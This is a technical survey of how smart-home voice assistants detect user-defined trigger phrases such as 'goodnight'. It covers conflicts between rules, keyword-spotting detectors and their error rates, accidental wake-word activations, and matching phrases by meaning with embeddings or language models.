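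The researchers tested the two approaches on 78 people, who each worked on seven of 14 tasks. More people succeeded with properties than with rules on every task, and the difference was statistically significant for five. The advantage was greatest when a task needed several rules. In one task, a robot vacuum cleaner kept getting caught on a curtain cord whenever the curtains were open. Fewer than 5% of the people writing rules covered both ways this could happen, while more than 55% of those using properties got it right. The tasks came partly from an earlier survey in which people had listed properties they wanted, so the tasks probably favoured AutoTap.

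AutoTap produced working rules for 157 of the 158 sets of correct properties from the participants. It failed when it had to close and lock an oven door at the same moment, because it can use only one action to leave a forbidden state. This limit could matter for the goodnight rule, which has three actions. AutoTap also repaired 23 of 25 rule sets that the researchers had deliberately broken. *TAPFixer* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2024), a more recent checker, repaired 86.65% of the faults caused by interactions between rules.

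### Conflicts between phrases

These checkers treat a trigger as something that either happens or does not. With a spoken trigger, the system also has to decide which phrase it heard, and two rules can match the same words. The four conflicts described here follow from how phrase matching works, not from measurements in real homes.

Two people may choose the same phrase for opposite actions. For example, one partner's "goodnight" turns off the bedroom heating and the other's turns it on low. If both rules run, the result depends on which command reaches the heater last. A checker should first standardise the spelling, since a recogniser may write "goodnight" or "good night". It then has to compare the rules' other fields, such as permitted speakers and hours. If each rule responds only to its owner's voice, or if their hours never overlap, both can stay. If both accept any adult at any time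 after nine, the assistant should ask the couple what they want before saving the second rule.

A short phrase can also be part of a longer one. Suppose "goodnight" shuts down the whole house, while "goodnight kids" turns off only the children's lights. If a parent says "goodnight kids", a system that looks for stored phrases anywhere in the transcript would run both rules and shut down the whole house. Matching the whole utterance literally avoids this, but if the parent pauses after "goodnight", the device may treat the command as complete. Waiting longer would help but would delay every ordinary "goodnight". It is safer to change one of the phrases, for instance "goodnight kids" to "kids' bedtime".

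Built-in commands are harder to check because they change. In one simple case, which Apple warns about, a shortcut named "What time is it?" replaces the standard answer. Before saving a phrase, an assistant could test what it already does in response to it. Replacing a cheerful reply to "goodnight" does no harm, but a user who chose "stop" or "call for help" as a trigger phrase could lose a command that they need in an emergency. The assistant would need to repeat the test after software updates, because an update can add a command that uses the same words. An assistant based on a language model has no complete list of commands to compare with the phrase, since it may also act on general remarks.

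One rule's spoken reply can contain another rule's trigger phrase. For example, "good morning" might start the coffee machine and make the assistant reply, "The coffee is on." Another rule uses "the coffee is on" to turn on the kitchen radio, and a second speaker in the kitchen picks up the reply. Requiring a wake word normally prevents this, but a speaker that is still listening for a follow-up could respond. If the radio rule's reply included "good morning", the two speakers could keep triggering each other.

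Existing checkers could find this loop if their models also included the fact that playing a sentence aloud can trigger any rule whose phrase occurs in it. That works for fixed replies, but a language model may word its reply differently each time, so the system would also have to track what its speakers are saying and ignore matches with those words.

A user can't realistically check every pair of phrases by hand. Alexa allows up to seven phrases per routine, so a household with 20 routines could have 140 phrases. There are 190 pairs of routines, and each pair requires 7 × 7 = 49 comparisons, for a total of 9,310. At five seconds each, these would take a person almost 13 hours. Software can do them almost instantly, and adding another routine with seven phrases requires only 980 more. Finding phrases that sound alike requires a similarity score instead of a test for matching text, but the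 number of comparisons is the same.

### Deciding which problems to report

A checker that reported every pattern would annoy people, because some of the patterns are useful. McCall and colleagues surveyed 447 smart-home users, 273 of whom answered questions about patterns that researchers had identified as problems. Only 41% said they would always want to avoid opposite behaviours, and 31% said the same of loops. For every pattern, at least 49% said they would "rarely" or "sometimes" like to have it at home. One of the patterns was several triggers leading to the same action. Alexa users create this pattern deliberately when they add alternative phrases to a rule, so a warning about it would appear every time somebody added "night, everyone" to the goodnight rule.

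The people who tried EUDebug seemed much less tolerant. Corno and colleagues had 15 students without programming experience enter 12 rules that together caused five problems. When EUDebug showed a warning, the students could save the new rule or discard it.

| Problem in the warning | Students who discarded the rule |
|---|---|
| Coming home turns the kitchen lamp both on and off | 14 of 15 |
| Locking the office door arms a camera, which unlocks the door | 15 of 15 |
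| Coming home turns the lamp on twice, once with changing colours | 3 of 15 |
| Playing a song posts two similar tweets | 13 of 15 |
| Three services copy the same photo to each other forever | 12 of 15 |

The difference probably comes from how the two studies presented the problems. The students saw specific rules that would turn a lamp on and off at the same time. The survey gave a general description and an example, and offered answers from "never" to "always". Someone might reasonably accept "opposite behaviours" in general if they were thinking of lights that go off at night and come on in the morning. Many respondents had also not fully understood the pattern. Only about half chose correctly when McCall and colleagues asked them to pick out the set of rules with opposite behaviours.

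The students' choices also show that different duplicates need different treatment. Few minded a lamp turning on twice, but most objected to posting two tweets. A second "lock the door" command changes nothing, so an assistant can ignore it, but it should tell the user if two rules each send the family a message at bedtime.

Some students discarded a rule without understanding the problem. Six students misunderstood the photo loop, and some of them thought it would only post the picture twice. Four of the 15 who rejected the office door rule had looked only at the new rule and missed the chain that led to it. None of these four had opened the step-by-step simulation, so an assistant that relies on users to ask for an explanation will miss some of those who need one.

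Between 66% and 89% of survey participants, depending on the pattern, said they would use a tool that looked for it. In one task, where a rule for a window was missing, 50% of participants wrote the right rule if the warning described the situation in which the home needed it. Only 19% succeeded when the warning stated only that a rule was missing, and 20% when it gave a full list of the events leading up to the problem. These were written exercises. *Helping Users Debug Trigger-Action Programs* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) examined the separate task of finding the cause after a real misfire.

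A warning about Sam's late return should be more specific than "This rule conflicts with another rule." The assistant could say, "If Sam comes home after you've said goodnight, the front door will unlock and stay unlocked. Should I lock it again once Sam is inside?"

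## Recognising the phrase by sound

Once the assistant has saved the goodnight rule, it has to notice when somebody says the phrase. Companies can train a detector for a fixed wake word on huge numbers of examples. Zhang, Partridge and colleagues generated 195 million examples for one experiment on "Hey Google" (*GraphemeAug*, 2025). Nobody has a collection like that for a phrase a household has just made up.

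Keyword spotting means finding a particular phrase in audio without transcribing everything. If the user supplies the phrase, engineers call it user-defined or open-vocabulary keyword spotting. A device with such a detector could respond to "goodnight" without a wake word, but it would have to ignore everything else people said near it all day.

### How a detector finds a new phrase

A detector can find a phrase that was not in its training data because it compares sounds instead of choosing from a fixed list of words. It turns the stored phrase into a vector (a list of numbers), does the same with the incoming audio, and measures how similar the two vectors are.

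The stored vector can come from recordings. Kim, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Toward Elastic Speech Inference*, use the encoder of an existing speech recogniser, the part that turns sound into numbers before the recogniser produces any text. They average the encoder's output over the length of each recording to get one vector, z, and then average the vectors of 40 recordings of the phrase:

r = (z₁ + z₂ + … + z₄₀) / 40

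New audio goes through the same encoder, and the detector calculates the cosine similarity between the result and r:

s = (z · r) / (|z| |r|)

The score is 1 if the two vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. If the score reaches a set threshold, the detector reports the phrase.

Few people would record "goodnight" 40 times, so many detectors accept typed text instead. In *CORD-KWS*, Gundluru, Arigala and Kodukula (2026) train two encoders together, one for audio and one for phonemes, the distinct sounds that make up a word. During training, the system compares every recording in a batch with every phrase in it and adjusts both encoders so that matching pairs score higher than mismatched ones. After training, the typed word "goodnight" produces a vector close to the vectors for recordings of it. The device calculates the typed phrase's vector once and stores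 it. Even with 140 stored phrases, the device encodes the incoming audio only once, then compares the result with each phrase using little computation. Some other detectors process the audio and the phrase together, so they have to repeat that work for every phrase.

An assistant can sometimes recognise a phrase better from its text than from a recording, which also contains background noise and one person's way of speaking. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Phoneme-Level Contrastive Learning for User-Defined Keyword Spotting with Flexible Enrollment*, tested both on easily confused phrases. The error rate was 13.94% with a recording, 9.96% with text and 8.47% with both. An assistant that learns a phrase by voice could therefore keep both the recording and its transcript.

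Training a detector to rank phrases correctly doesn't guarantee that one threshold will work for all of them. Suppose one recording scores 0.8 against the right phrase and 0.6 against a wrong one, and a noisier recording scores 0.5 and 0.3. The right phrase scores higher both times, but a threshold of 0.55 would accept the wrong phrase in the first recording and reject the right one in the second. Gundluru and colleagues point out that the usual training method allows such shifts, because adding the same amount to all of a recording's scores leaves their ranking unchanged. They added a training step that pushes the scores of matching pairs towards 1 and those of confusable pairs towards 0. In their smaller model, this reduced the error rate on confusable phrases from 12.74% to 11.46%.

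### Setting the threshold

Three measures describe how well a detector works:

- The **false accept rate** is the share of audio without the phrase that the detector accepts.
- The **false reject rate** is the share of genuine utterances of the phrase that it misses.
- The **equal error rate** is the value of both at the threshold where they are the same.

False accepts are a narrower category than false firings. When a detector accepts a "goodnight" from the television, that is a false firing but not a false accept, because the detector identified the word correctly.

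Raising the threshold reduces false accepts but increases false rejects. In *Unacceptable, where is my privacy?*, Schönherr, Golla and colleagues (2020) examined the software of an Amazon Echo speaker and found that it normally accepted its wake word at a score above 0.57. The threshold dropped to 0.43 while the speaker was playing music or in a call, presumably because the device would otherwise have missed too many genuine commands over the noise.

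Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Keyword Spotting for User-Defined Keywords Leveraging Text-Independent Speaker Verification*, show how much the threshold matters for user-defined phrases. They used LibriPhrase, a benchmark of phrases of one to four words taken from audiobook recordings. Each test pairs a stored phrase with a clip. In the easy mismatched pairs the two sound very different, like "apartment" and "water". In the hard ones they sound similar, like "apartment" and "abatement". These are the results when the detector accepts any speaker:

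| Threshold setting | Phrases missed, easy test | Phrases missed, hard test |
|---|---|---|
| 1% false accepts | 6.72% | 83.11% |
| 10% false accepts | 0.43% | 31.69% |
| Equal error rate | 2.38% | 17.48% |

At the strictest setting on the easy test, someone who said "goodnight" every night would have to repeat it about once every two weeks. On the hard test, a threshold that held false accepts to 1% would miss the phrase on five nights out of six. No threshold works well there because the scores for right and wrong phrases overlap too much. Whether a household should prefer missed phrases or false accepts depends on what the rule does.

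### Phrases that sound alike

"Good light" is hard to tell from "goodnight" because the two differ by only one consonant. Detectors have improved on pairs like this, but less than on easy ones. The table gives equal error rates on LibriPhrase for CMCD, a detector from 2022, and three detectors from 2026. The CMCD figures come from a comparison in *Pixel-KWS* (Arigala, Gundluru and colleagues, 2026). The MALEFA detector comes from *MALEFA* (Li, Lo and colleagues, 2026).

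| Detector | Easy pairs | Hard pairs |
|---|---|---|
| CMCD | 8.42% | 32.90% |
| MALEFA | 1.14% | 13.91% |
| CORD-KWS | 0.43% | 9.64% |
| Pixel-KWS | 0.41% | 9.57% |

The error rate on hard pairs was about four times the rate on easy pairs in 2022, and is 23 times as high with the newest detector. Some of the remaining errors are unavoidable because the benchmark includes pairs that sound identical, such as "the prince's" and "the princes".

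Shared vowels seem to be a particular problem. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025) noticed this in live demonstrations and user feedback, and their measurements in *LLM-Synth4KWS*, a Google DeepMind paper, support it. Their error measure was the area under the curve of false accepts against false rejects across all thresholds, where smaller is better. It was 0.490% when they compared a word with all the others in a set of 35 commands, and 0.915% when they compared it only with words containing the same or a similar vowel.

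To reduce the confusion, Zhu and colleagues asked a language model for 100 words containing each of the 20 English vowels, had a speech synthesiser say each word 100 times in different voices, and added the results to the training data. The error measure on hard LibriPhrase pairs, which is an area under a curve and not the share of pairs the detector got wrong, fell from 14.4% to 12.6%. The improvement applied only to clips lasting about a second. On the full benchmark, where most clips are shorter, there was no gain. On the 35 commands, the new model was slightly worse than the old one when the false accept rate was below 1%, which is the range where a device that listens all day would have to operate.

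Zhang and colleagues generated confusable phrases such as "Hey Poogle" and "Rey Gougle" by adding, removing or replacing letters in "Hey Google", then had a synthesiser read them out. The detector's score for telling "Hey Google" apart from similar synthetic phrases rose from 96.9% to 98.8% after training on phrases with up to three changes, which closed 61% of the gap to a perfect score. On 3,779 recordings of real people saying confusable English phrases, a version trained on single-letter changes closed 54% of the gap. Detection of the real phrase stayed about as good as before. The variety of phrases mattered more than the number of changes in each. However, this detector was built for one fixed phrase, and retraining a detector for every phrase a household invents would be much less practical.

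LibriPhrase is a weak test of longer phrases with the same beginning, because most of its mismatched pairs differ within the first few phonemes. In *No Word Left Behind*, Liu, Huang and Quan (2026) found that detectors can give too much weight to the start of a phrase and confuse "turn the volume up" with "turn the volume down". A household that uses "goodnight upstairs" and "goodnight downstairs" for different rules could have the same problem. The paper's test uses synthetic speech, and the first difference can come anywhere in the phrase. On this test, the detector SLiCK had an equal error rate of 64.4%, which is worse than guessing. Giving every position equal weight reduced this to 29.3%, and adding similar phrases to the training data reduced it to 16.2%. But the extra training data also raised the error rate on single-word commands from 8.87% to 18.75%.

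### False alarms in a day of talk

A benchmark contains about as many right phrases as wrong ones, but almost nothing people say at home is a trigger phrase. The MALEFA paper therefore also tests its detector on 12 hours of recorded meetings, cut into two-second clips. An earlier detector, PhonMatchNet, wrongly accepted 17.879% of the clips, while MALEFA wrongly accepted 0.007%.

To see what these rates would mean at home, suppose a device picks up four hours of speech a day, including the television. That is 14,400 seconds, or 7,200 two-second windows.

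- PhonMatchNet: 7,200 × 0.17879 ≈ 1,287 false alarms a day
- MALEFA: 7,200 × 0.00007 ≈ 0.5 a day, or one every two days

The calculation assumes that the device listens for a single phrase with no wake word before it, that speech at home is as easy to reject as speech in meetings, and that the threshold stays the same. It also treats each window as a separate decision and counts every mistake as a separate alarm.

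At a rate of 0.007%, the device would have one false alarm every two days. The household says "goodnight" to the assistant only once a day, so a third of all activations would be mistakes. The rule's other conditions would reduce false alarms. If the rule works only after nine in the evening, and one of the four hours of speech falls after nine, it would misfire about once every eight days. Adding phrases would increase false alarms, to about 70 a day with 140 equally reliable phrases.

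The 0.007% figure is also uncertain because it represents only one or two mistakes for each phrase tested, out of 21,600 clips in twelve hours of meetings. Li and colleagues don't report how many genuine phrases MALEFA would miss at the threshold they used for the meetings, and a detector that never responded would have no false alarms. MALEFA's false alarm rate was about 2,500 times lower than PhonMatchNet's, but its equal error rate on hard pairs fell only from 18.82% to 13.91%. Part of the drop in false alarms may therefore come from scores being lower relative to the threshold, and not from a better ability to tell phrases apart.

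A phrase could fall across the boundary between two pieces of audio, so real devices don't cut speech into separate two-second pieces. CORD-KWS slides a one-second window along the audio in steps of a hundredth of a second, which gives 1.44 million windows in four hours. Multiplying that number by a false accept rate would greatly overstate the number of false alarms, since neighbouring windows contain almost the same sound. Kim and colleagues therefore group consecutive windows that score above the threshold into one event. A new event can begin only after the score has dropped below the threshold and at least a second has passed since the last detection.

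Kim and colleagues tested this on continuous audio with the phrase "Hey Snips". The full model had 0.47 false alarms an hour and missed 4.51% of genuine phrases, while a smaller version had 0.26 an hour and missed 6.72%. With four hours of speech a day, that is about two false alarms a day for the full model and one for the smaller version. These figures are probably a better guide to how an always-listening device would perform than MALEFA's, but they still favour the detector, because they chose the threshold using 150 recordings of the phrase and 5,000 of other speech, which a household wouldn't have for a new phrase.

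### Accidental activations in 2020 and since

The most detailed measurements of finished products date from 2020 and cover fixed wake words. Schönherr and colleagues put 11 smart speakers from eight manufacturers in a soundproof chamber, about a metre from a loudspeaker. They played 24-hour samples of television series, news and speech, and used light sensors to record when a speaker's indicator lit up. They played each sample twice, replayed every suspected trigger ten times, and had two people check that the audio did not contain the wake word or a related word. The results for the English-language devices cover 13 samples, or 312 hours of audio.

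| Wake word | Accidental triggers |
|---|---|
| Cortana or Hey Cortana | 198 |
| Alexa | 100 |
| Computer | 80 |
| Amazon | 67 |
| Echo | 43 |
| OK Google or Hey Google | 23 |
| Hey Siri | 9 |

"Alexa" was triggered by mistake about once every three hours of audio. "A lesson" triggered "Alexa", "commuter" triggered "Computer", and "a city" triggered "Hey Siri". A second check on the device maker's servers rejected about half of the triggers overall and nearly all of Cortana's. Six hours of noise without speech or music caused no triggers.

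Dubois, Kolcun and colleagues (2020), in *When Speakers Are All Ears*, found similar rates with 134 hours of television. Across all the programmes, the devices that woke most often did so 0.40 times an hour. The two studies differ on how repeatable the mistakes are. Dubois and colleagues found that most activations occurred in fewer than a quarter of the repetitions, while Schönherr and colleagues found that around 75% of the triggers for Amazon and Google devices worked at least four times out of ten. Schönherr and colleagues' figure is probably higher because they had already discarded suspected triggers that never worked on replay. Either way, playing a confusable phrase once is not enough to show that it is safe.

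More recent studies measure different things. *Not All Speech Is Intent* (2026) tests a filter that runs after speech recognition and tries to block unintentional activations. On a set of interactions that a baseline system had misjudged, it blocked 39.88% of the unintentional activations and accepted 70.32% of the intentional ones. These figures do not show how often a device wakes by mistake in an hour. *Training Intelligent Voice Assistant Wakeup with Controllable Synthetic Conversations* (2026) reports 516.6 false accepts an hour for a general voice model, but those were responses to speech addressed to someone else, not misheard wake words. Neither study repeats the 2020 tests on current devices, so the older counts are still useful for comparing wake words but not for predicting how a new device will behave.

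### Choosing a phrase

Length is the easiest property to get right. Microsoft's *Recommendations and guidelines for keyword recognition* advises developers to choose a phrase that takes no more than two seconds to say, ideally with four to seven syllables. "Goodnight" has only two. In current products, the wake word brings the total to five, as in "Alexa, goodnight", but a device that listened for "goodnight" alone would have very little sound to recognise.

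Schönherr and colleagues recommend wake phrases of two words instead of one, because "Hey Cortana" had fewer confusable words than "Cortana". But "Echo" had fewer than either, despite being the shortest wake word they tested. A phrase needs to sound different from common words, and making it longer is only one way to do that.

For the same reason, the phrase shouldn't share its vowels with something people often say, or with another stored phrase. If two rules need related names, the names should differ at the beginning. "Upstairs goodnight" and "downstairs goodnight" are safer than "goodnight upstairs" and "goodnight downstairs". Finally, the phrase should be rare in ordinary talk, because even a perfect detector will accept "goodnight" when someone says it to a child. "Operation bedtime" has six syllables and varied vowels, and few people would say it by accident. It is also harder to remember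 than "goodnight", so a guest or a tired owner may get it wrong.

A tool could check most of this before saving the phrase. It could easily count syllables and compare the openings of stored phrases, and it could use a collection of transcribed conversations to estimate how common the phrase is without recording the household. Finding words that sound like the phrase is harder. *LeakyPick* (2020) found 89 words that an Echo Dot mistook for "Alexa", and 52 of them differed from it by at least three changes in a simple phonetic spelling. A tool that warned only about words one or two changes away would have missed more than half.

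Schönherr and colleagues improved on this by giving different changes different costs:

distance = (s × substitutions + d × deletions + i × insertions) / number of phonemes

The weights that best predicted real triggers were 1.46 for replaced sounds (s), 1.30 for missing sounds (d) and 0.24 for extra sounds (i). The penalty for each change also depended on the phonemes involved. Of the 52 words in the test that could trigger "Alexa", 24 were among the 100 closest by this measure, compared with 9 when every change counted equally. *A Theoretical Framework for Acoustic Neighbor Embeddings* (2024) describes another method, which compares a proposed wake word with a whole vocabulary and predicts how often accidental triggers will occur.

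Both methods only estimate what a particular detector will do. The tool could also generate similar phrases, as Zhang and colleagues did for training, synthesise them in several voices, and test them on the household's own detector. It should repeat each one several times, since a confusable phrase may trigger the detector only occasionally. If "good light" triggers it, the warning should name that phrase and offer an alternative: "'Goodnight' is short, and I may mistake 'good light' for it. Would you like to use 'operation bedtime' instead?"

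The tool should also check the characters in the typed phrase, because copied text can contain letters from another alphabet that look the same on screen. When Arigala and colleagues replaced letters with lookalikes wherever they could, the equal error rate of an ordinary letter-based detector on easy pairs rose from 0.43% to 25.68%. Their own detector, which works from an image of each letter, reached only 2.65%. A tool with an ordinary detector could convert the lookalikes back to standard letters, or read the phrase aloud and ask the user whether it sounds right.

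## Recognising the phrase in other words

Even with a perfect transcript, the assistant may be unsure whether the user has given the signal. The goodnight rule stores only the word "goodnight", but a tired user may say "Night, everyone" and expect the same result. A user who comes home from a party at eleven may say "I had a good night", which contains the stored word with a space added, without wanting the assistant to do anything.

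If a user's trigger phrase is "good night", an assistant that accepts only the exact phrase will ignore both "Night, everyone" and "I had a good night". An assistant that matches by meaning should recognise "Night, everyone" as the trigger, but it may also mistake "I had a good night" for it.

| Method | What the system compares | "Night, everyone" | "I had a good night" |
|---|---|---|---|
| String match | The whole utterance with the stored phrase | Missed | Ignored |
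| Listed alternatives | The whole utterance with each phrase on a list | Fires if the user has listed it | Ignored |
| Embedding similarity | Numerical representations of the two meanings | Probably fires | May fire |
| Language model | The utterance with all the rules at once | Probably fires | Probably ignored |

The results for embeddings and language models are only what one would expect, since they depend on the model and its settings.

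### Matching the exact words

A string match needs very little computation. The system converts the transcript to lower case, removes the punctuation, standardises the spelling of "good night" and checks whether the result equals the stored phrase. It uses no score or threshold, so the same transcript always gives the same answer.

People usually add other words to a trigger phrase, so a system that requires an exact match will miss "Um, goodnight" and "Okay, goodnight then". A developer can have the system remove a fixed list of filler words before it checks for a match. Searching for the phrase anywhere in the sentence is a worse fix, because a system that treats "good night" and "goodnight" as the same word would also match "I had a good night".

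Listing alternative phrases, as Alexa allows, covers more wordings, but the user has to predict what they will say when half asleep. A language model could help by suggesting several wordings when the user teaches the rule, and the user could cross out any that they also say to their family. At bedtime the system would still only compare strings, and the user would have approved every phrase that can start the rule.

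### Comparing meanings as vectors

Embedding similarity works like the sound detectors that compare a stored phrase with incoming audio, except that its vectors represent the meaning of text instead of the sound of speech.

A single similarity score can't separate what a sentence is about from what the speaker wants. Suppose "Night, everyone" scores 0.74 against "goodnight", and "I had a good night" scores 0.78. Any threshold low enough to accept the first will also accept the second, even though the second isn't a request. Sentences that quote or negate the phrase cause a similar problem.

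The system could also store descriptions of when the rule should not fire. Researchers have tried this with agent skills. An agent skill is a set of written instructions, such as how to build a spreadsheet, that a language model loads when the skill's description fits a request. Choosing a skill resembles choosing a rule, but the requests in these studies are typed, usually much longer than a spoken trigger phrase, and always meant for the machine.

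Gautam, Radhakrishna and Gulwani (2026), in *SKILLAXE*, describe a way to check whether a skill's description draws a clear boundary. Their system collects the phrases that describe when to use the skill and when not to, and turns each into a vector. Because the same word can appear on both sides, it blends each phrase's vector with one for the surrounding sentence. For example, a description might include "create a new spreadsheet from scratch" as a reason to use the skill, but exclude chart images without spreadsheets. The word "spreadsheet" alone would have the same vector in both places, and adding the sentence context separates the two vectors. A goodnight rule would need this too, since "night" would appear in both "use when someone says night to everyone" and "do not use when someone describes their night".

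The system then measures distances between the phrases, where distance is 1 minus the cosine similarity. If the "use when" phrases are all very close together, the skill may cover too few kinds of request. If the exclusions are on average close to the "use when" phrases, the skill may load for the wrong requests. The strictest measure looks only at the worst case:

boundary sharpness = min (1 − cos(a, b))

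Here a is any "use when" phrase and b is any exclusion. A description can have good average separation and still contain one pair that is very close together. When a user saves a rule, an assistant could find that pair and ask, "Should 'I had a good night' turn off the lights?"

Gautam and colleagues raised the share of tasks an agent completed from 32.5% to 41.6% by improving skills that a language model had written. But their procedure also rewrote the instructions inside the skills, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the distance measures.

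### Asking a language model which rule applies

A language model can read the utterance and all the rules together, so it can use distinctions that a single similarity score loses. *Botender* (Kuo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a working system of this kind. Members of a community on the chat platform Discord build a shared bot by writing tasks in plain English, each with a trigger and an action. One group wrote the trigger "Detect angry or aggressive language", which no list of phrases could cover, and the bot responds like an old cowboy calming his horse.

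For every message, a language model called the orchestrator receives the ID and trigger of each task, the message, and the name of the channel. It returns the ID of the matching task, choosing the most relevant if several match, or 0 if none does. A second model then receives the chosen task's action and writes the reply. In a home, the orchestrator should return the ID of the goodnight rule for "Night, everyone" and 0 for "I had a good night".

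The orchestrator's prompt tests whether the message is "relevant" to the trigger, which would be too loose a test for controlling a door lock. A remark about a good night is arguably relevant to "goodnight". A home assistant should instead check whether the speaker wants the rule to run now.

Returning a single ID could also cause problems if both partners have a goodnight rule. The model would choose one, and the other partner might not find out why their rule had stopped working. Some of Botender's users had the same concern and asked for test cases that would reveal conflicting triggers.

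Kuo and colleagues studied whether Botender helped people improve their bots, not how often the orchestrator chose the right task. The agent-skill studies are more useful for evidence on accuracy.

### Similar rules and unclear names

In Zhu, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *SkillCoach*, language models had to pick the right skills for a task from a library that also contained 50 wrong ones. The models could list, search and read the skills before choosing. The score was F1, which penalises both missing a required skill and adding a wrong one:

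F1 = 2 × correct choices / (skills chosen + skills required)

A perfect selection scores 1. The models did much worse when the wrong skills resembled the right ones.

| Model | F1 with 50 unrelated skills | F1 with 50 similar skills |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.84 | 0.59 |
| Opus 4.7 | 0.87 | 0.71 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.70 | 0.46 |

The size of the library also mattered. GPT-5.5's score had fallen by at least 0.10 once there were about 55 wrong skills, and Opus 4.7's once there were about 195. A household with 20 routines is well below both numbers, so similarity between routines is probably a bigger risk than how many there are. "Goodnight", "goodnight kids" and "bedtime" would be harder to tell apart than "goodnight" and "party time".

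Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Agent Skills*, found the same pattern with embeddings. The skill with the highest similarity score was correct 97.7% of the time when the library held five skills chosen at random, 70.5% when it held five similar skills, and 53.4% when it held 100 similar skills. When language models chose from similar skills, 53.1% of their choices were correct in the smallest libraries and 43.7% in the largest. The models could choose several skills and often picked the right one along with some wrong ones, so these results do not show that embeddings are better.

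These mistakes hardly affected the agents' work. In a separate test where agents carried out the tasks, the share of correct skills among those they used fell from 29.6% to 3.3% as the libraries grew from five skills to 100, but the share of tasks they completed stayed about the same, at 36.4% and 39.3%. An agent that opens the wrong instructions can ignore them or still find something useful in them. This result does not carry over to spoken triggers, because a home assistant that picks the wrong rule immediately carries it out, for example by turning off the lights.

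Adding new skills can also stop a model from choosing an old one. *SKILL++* (2026) tested a model that chose skills by name and description alone as the library grew to 731 skills. Each request needed three to five skills, and the model could choose five. It found every skill it needed for 92.5% of requests when the library had 87 skills, but for only 36.4% when it had 731. Of 115 requests that had worked when their skills first became available, 62 later failed, even though neither those skills nor the model had changed. When the added skills were random rather than similar, the success rate fell only from 97.0% to 84.3%.

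The researchers addressed this by rewriting the name and description of each new skill before adding it. Each new description starts with how the skill differs from the most similar skill and ends with a list of related tasks it does not cover. This raised the final success rate from 36.4% to 76.3%.

A new skill sometimes took the place of an older one that had the same name and did the same kind of work. Clearer names alone reduced these errors from 38 to 12. The names had to be informative, because adding a meaningless suffix to make each one unique did not help. By analogy, "nursery goodnight" would be a better name for a second rule than "goodnight 2". But an assistant can't simply rename a spoken rule, because the user has to say the name. It can suggest another phrase, or keep the phrase and add a clearer description for the model to read.

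### When no rule applies

Most of these tests use requests that have a correct skill, but in a home, almost nothing people say should trigger a rule. *SkillCoach* includes some requests that no skill fits, and most models correctly chose nothing, even when the library contained related skills.

Models have done worse with standing instructions, which are stored preferences that apply only to some requests. For example, a user might tell an assistant that they like Persian food. When they later say "I'm hungry", the assistant should search for Persian restaurants, but when they book a flight, it should ignore the preference. *Interpreting User Requests in the Context of Natural Language Standing Instructions* (Moghe, Xia and colleagues, 2023) introduces a dataset called NLSI to test this. It contains more than 2,400 dialogues in 17 areas such as travel and restaurants. Each dialogue comes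 with about ten standing instructions, of which about two are relevant.

The system first selects the instructions that apply, then turns the request and those instructions into commands for a service such as a restaurant search. The dataset covers six situations, including requests to which no instruction applies and requests that contradict an instruction, in which case the request takes priority. The same rule would suit a request like "Goodnight, but leave the hall light on".

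The best system got every detail of the commands right in only 46% of cases. That figure combines both steps, whereas a spoken trigger mainly needs the selection step, because the rule already stores its actions. But the dataset is easier than a real home in one respect, because Moghe and colleagues took the irrelevant instructions from unrelated areas, so a model rarely had to choose between similar instructions.

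*TAPS* (Taktasheva and Dalton, 2025) used the same dataset but gave the models the correct instructions, so it tested only the second step. Its method adds tags to each instruction. In "If I'm looking for Events, I'd like them to be in New York", one tag marks the whole sentence as being about an event search and another marks "New York" as the city. The model still sees the original wording, which is another reason to store that wording with a rule's other fields.

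Tagging every request slightly reduced GPT-4o's share of fully correct answers, from 56.3% to 55.5%. TAPS therefore has the model answer first and adds tags only if the model gave that answer a low probability. This raised GPT-4o's share to 58.6% and increased the share for Llama 3, a much smaller model, from 41.8% to 51.2%. An assistant could similarly run a slower second check only on utterances it is unsure about.

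In *BenchPreS*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) provide the clearest evidence that models apply stored instructions too readily. They asked models to write formal messages, for example to a tax official, for users whose stored preferences included jokes and emojis. Gemini 3 Pro applied 86.48% of the preferences it should have left out, and GPT-5.2 applied 40.95%. Telling the models to use only suitable preferences reduced these figures to 12.80% and 21.52%, and the models still applied most of the suitable ones. A home assistant's prompt should include a similar instruction, but it would not be enough to protect a door lock.

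In *Over-Personalization Is a Decision Failure*, Jang, Jun and Lee (2026) looked for the cause of over-personalization. They asked models to label each stored preference "apply" or "suppress", either as the whole task or as a first step before writing a response. On the BenchPreS data, the smallest model, Ministral-3-8B, suppressed 84% of unsuitable preferences when it only had to label them, but only 19% when it also had to write the response. Larger models changed less. Gemma-4-31B, for instance, fell from 99% to 90%.

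To find out whether the models could no longer tell the two kinds of preference apart, the researchers calculated a score from the probability that the model gave to each label:

score = log p(apply) − log p(suppress)

A positive score means that the model favours applying the preference. Telling the model that it would have to write a response afterwards was enough to raise the scores. Suitable preferences still tended to score higher than unsuitable ones, so the model still distinguished between them but was more inclined to apply both. Subtracting a fixed amount from every score reduced the unsuitable uses and kept most of the suitable ones.

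This may also explain why models were good at choosing no skill in the SkillCoach test, where they only had to select skills and not carry out the task. A home assistant should therefore first have a model check only whether any rule applies, before composing a reply or running actions. Botender already separates these steps. These experiments gave the model the stored instructions directly, so they don't show whether it would still recall a rule after a long conversation.

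### Choosing how strictly to match

The case for literal matching is that people can learn how it behaves. If "goodnight" worked yesterday, it will work today as long as the recogniser hears it correctly. If "Night, everyone" fails, the assistant can say that the phrase isn't on the list, and the user can add it. With matching by meaning, the phrases that trigger a rule can change when the user adds another rule that seems unrelated or the maker updates the model. Under literal matching, a new rule can interfere with an old phrase only if it uses the same words.

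The case for matching by meaning is that people forget exact phrases. A guest may never have learned them, and a household with 20 routines has many to remember. Strict matching can also be unsafe, because a user who says the wrong words may go to bed with the front door unlocked.

The choice between matching by meaning and matching literally should depend on what happens if the assistant is wrong. Matching by meaning suits lights and music, because the user can reverse a mistake in seconds. Locks, alarms and purchases call for literal matching, with a list of alternatives that the user has approved. For harmless rules, the assistant can try a literal match first and use a model only if that fails, so that the exact phrase works regardless of the model's output.

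The goodnight rule combines both kinds of action, so it is safer to match the whole rule as strictly as its riskiest action requires. If the assistant split the rule, so that "Night, everyone" turned off the lights but only "goodnight" also locked the doors and armed the alarm, a user who saw the lights go off would probably assume that the doors had locked too. When the whole rule needs a strict match, a failed match leaves the lights on, and the user can see that the rule has not run.

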